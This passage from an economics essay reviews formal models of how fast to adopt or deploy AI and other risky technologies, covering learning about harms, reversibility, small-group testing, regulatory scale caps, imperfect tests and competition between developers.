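
Q_N and Q_O measure the output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. ρ is the discount rate, and δ is the damage after a disaster as a multiple of the sector's output. p is the planner's current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

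The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. The right side is the chance that the sector is caught in a disaster in the next moment, multiplied by everything it would lose from then on.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated the rule with a discount rate of 4 percent, 2 percent growth for the old technology and an initial p of 20 percent. Any disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. Damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. The planner took about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grew at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grew at 3.8 percent.

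Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. In a sector where damage would be three times output and the new technology is already 20 percent better than the old one, the rule is to adopt once p is below 3.6 percent if growth is 2.6 percent. If growth is 3.8 percent, p has to fall below 0.64 percent.

The article describes gradual adoption as a way to allow more learning, but it doesn't compare a planner who learns with one who doesn't. The rule provides part of that comparison because it depends on the planner's current estimate, p, but not on how p will change. If p is 20 percent today, a planner who will revise it as years pass without a disaster makes the same choice today as one who will never revise it. Until a disaster strikes, every sector can switch back freely, so adopting the technology today doesn't restrict what the planner can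 do with next year's estimate.

As in Webster's main results, learning changes later policy but not today's. Under the formula, with growth of 2.6 percent, the planner who revises p begins adoption after about 18 years and finishes after a little over 40. The planner who keeps p at 20 percent begins after 37 years and never extends adoption beyond 70 percent of sectors.

Both planners would still notice a disaster and withdraw where they could. The ability to withdraw favours more adoption, because the right side of the rule would be twice as large if no sector could withdraw after a disaster.

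The long delays depend on how quickly a hidden danger would become apparent. If a disaster would arrive after two years on average, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after 11 or 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman warned that such values were hugely uncertain and that their conclusions depend on the assumptions. One assumption they singled out for further work was that using the technology does not affect how fast society learns about it.

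### Information that comes from use

If developers and regulators learn about harm mainly by watching people use a system, delaying the system also delays that learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm without adoption. It also includes a planner who never learns, so the model isolates the effect of learning.

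In each of two periods, the planner chooses what share of AI to adopt, from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b, and if AI is harmful it does damage d, which is larger than b. Under learning by doing, the chance of detecting the harm equals the share adopted in the first period.

The table gives the best first-period share when lab tests are perfect, b is 1, d is 4, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. An optimistic planner puts the chance of harm at 20 percent and a pessimistic one at 28 percent.

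| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Either | 1 | 0 |
| From lab tests | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| From lab tests | No | 0 | 0 |
| From adoption | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| From adoption | No | 0.69 | 0.42 |

With lab tests and reversible adoption, expected learning doesn't change the decision, for the reason Webster gave. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist who expects lab results waits for them. With these numbers, waiting is the best choice only if she puts the chance of harm between 15 and 25 percent. Below 15 percent, even a perfect test isn't worth the benefit lost by waiting.

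Learning by doing can make a pessimist adopt AI that she would otherwise reject. If the chance of harm is 28 percent, adopting it for one period has an expected loss of 0.12. But if it proves harmless, she can keep the benefit of 1 in the second period, a prospect worth 0.65 when she decides whether to adopt. Early adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 39 percent. The formula printed in Gans's manuscript mistakenly gives a limit of 61 percent because it has a minus sign where his derivation requires a plus.

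When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes the optimist more cautious and the pessimist less cautious. Both adopt AI partially, to get some information without committing everyone. The pessimist does this only within a narrow range. Gans's upper limit for that range works out at 33 percent, but above about 29 percent she does better by adopting nothing, an option he doesn't compare with partial adoption in his derivation.

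Gans says that learning "accelerates" adoption whenever it raises the return to adopting a little more. A higher return doesn't always change the decision. For example, an optimist who can reverse adoption has a stronger reason to adopt early if she learns by doing, but she would have adopted fully anyway.

He also considered spending that reduces the damage, such as better cybersecurity or tools against misinformation. Under learning by doing with reversible adoption, this spending partly replaces learning. If it cut the damage in the example from 4 to 2, the boost that learning gives to early adoption would fall by two thirds, and adoption would be worthwhile for the pessimist even if she never learned anything.

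The deployment example changes in a similar way if the developer can learn only by deploying. In the version where withdrawal works, deploying now is worth 10 − 0.01H + 27, so she deploys if H is below 3,700. Without learning, the limit is 1,000. In the irreversible version, where any deployment does the whole harm, the limit is 400 with or without learning, because the information arrives only after the harm.

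### Testing on a few people first

Developers can also try a system on a small group. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this "beta testing" for a system that the developer can withdraw. In the model, the chance of getting useful information rises with the number of testers, steeply at first and then more slowly, and enough testers guarantee it.

If the expected harm is below the benefit, the planner releases the system to everyone at once. If it is above the benefit, she tests the system on

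κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

people, up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the population, κ is the number of testers that guarantees information, and α, which is less than 1, sets how quickly the chance of information rises. Λ is the expected later gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss from each tester now.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, testing the system on 100 of them would guarantee that the planner learns something, and α is one half. If Λ is 0.1, she tests it on 25 people and has an even chance of learning something. If Λ is half as large, she tests it on about six people and the chance falls to one in four.

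Guerreiro and his colleagues note that the planner would give a system in this risky category to nobody if release yielded no information. So in their model, learning alone raises early release from zero to a small test group. Learning doesn't change the first decision for systems that already seem safe enough to release. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of limiting deployment to learn about risks.

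The result assumes that the test can be contained. The model represents irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any reason to wait for information. The model therefore can't show whether a planner should hold back a system whose harm would spread beyond the testers.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company learns about the danger in both ways, by scaling up and by letting time pass. It gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm.

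Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the regulation that does best in the worst case, whatever the company might be learning privately. They proved that it is a cap on the scale of the technology, which the regulator adjusts as news arrives. The company can always stay below the cap, and since it is less cautious than society, it will do so only for reasons that society would share. The regulator also has no incentive to abandon this policy later.

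They didn't solve the case without learning, but its solution follows from their assumptions. The yearly payoff depends only on the scale and on beliefs about the danger. If beliefs never changed, the planner would still limit the scale, but she would choose it at the start and keep it. The gradual path therefore comes entirely from learning. Whether learning makes the first step smaller or larger depends on how much information comes from waiting and how much from scaling up.

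Slow deployment can also be worthwhile for a reason other than learning, though people often confuse the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to extend the model so that a dangerous technology may become safe over time, for instance through safety research, but does so more slowly if it is already widely used. A planner would then have a reason to wait even if she never learned how dangerous the technology had been.

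The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) included this kind of safety progress in a working paper on when to develop superintelligence. For many combinations of assumptions, he favoured moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He judged the timing by its effect on people already alive, some of whom would die because of a delay. He also warned that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

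### Unreliable tests and rivals

The developer who holds a system back in the irreversible example expects a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test detects an unsafe system with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, she deploys. With H at 200, holding back is worth 10 + 17s, compared with 20 for deploying now. Expecting the test therefore changes her decision only if it catches at least 59 percent of unsafe systems.

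False alarms also weaken the case for waiting. If the test catches every unsafe system, waiting is the better choice only if the test fails fewer than 26 percent of safe systems.

A developer may not know how good her tests will be. In the example, if she thinks there is only an even chance that a perfect test will exist, holding back is worth 18.5, so she deploys now. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that regulators often can't know what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether learning is possible, and for this reason recommends hard limits on quantity.

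Competition has much the same effect as a poor test. Suppose that if the developer holds back, a rival may deploy a system with the same flaw in the first period. If the rival deploys and the system is unsafe, the harm of 200 occurs anyway. The developer cares about harm whoever causes it, and her own deployment adds none once the rival has deployed. If the rival deploys, holding back is worth 10 to her on average, instead of 27. Holding back is still better than deploying now if the chance that the rival deploys is below 41 percent, or below 22 percent if the rival would also take half of her second-period benefit.

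Above those limits, both developers deploy now and the learning effect disappears, even though the information would be valuable if everyone waited.

A similar problem arises if the developer doesn't bear all the harm. With H at 200, expecting a perfect test makes her hold back only if she counts more than 65 percent of the harm as her own loss. Acemoglu and Lensman found that firms adopt a risky technology too early if they ignore part of the damage. A tax equal to the damage they ignore would correct this, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax fails if developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. They recommend that the regulator require a limited test and decide on wider release after seeing the results.

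Rivals can also make a developer too slow to deploy if information comes from deployment. In the version where withdrawal works, with H at 2,000, deploying to learn is worth 17 to a developer acting alone. If a rival deploys first and the results are public, she can wait and deploy only if the system is safe, which is worth 27 if she ignores the harm the rival's system may do. Each developer would then prefer the other to go first, and if both wait, neither learns anything.
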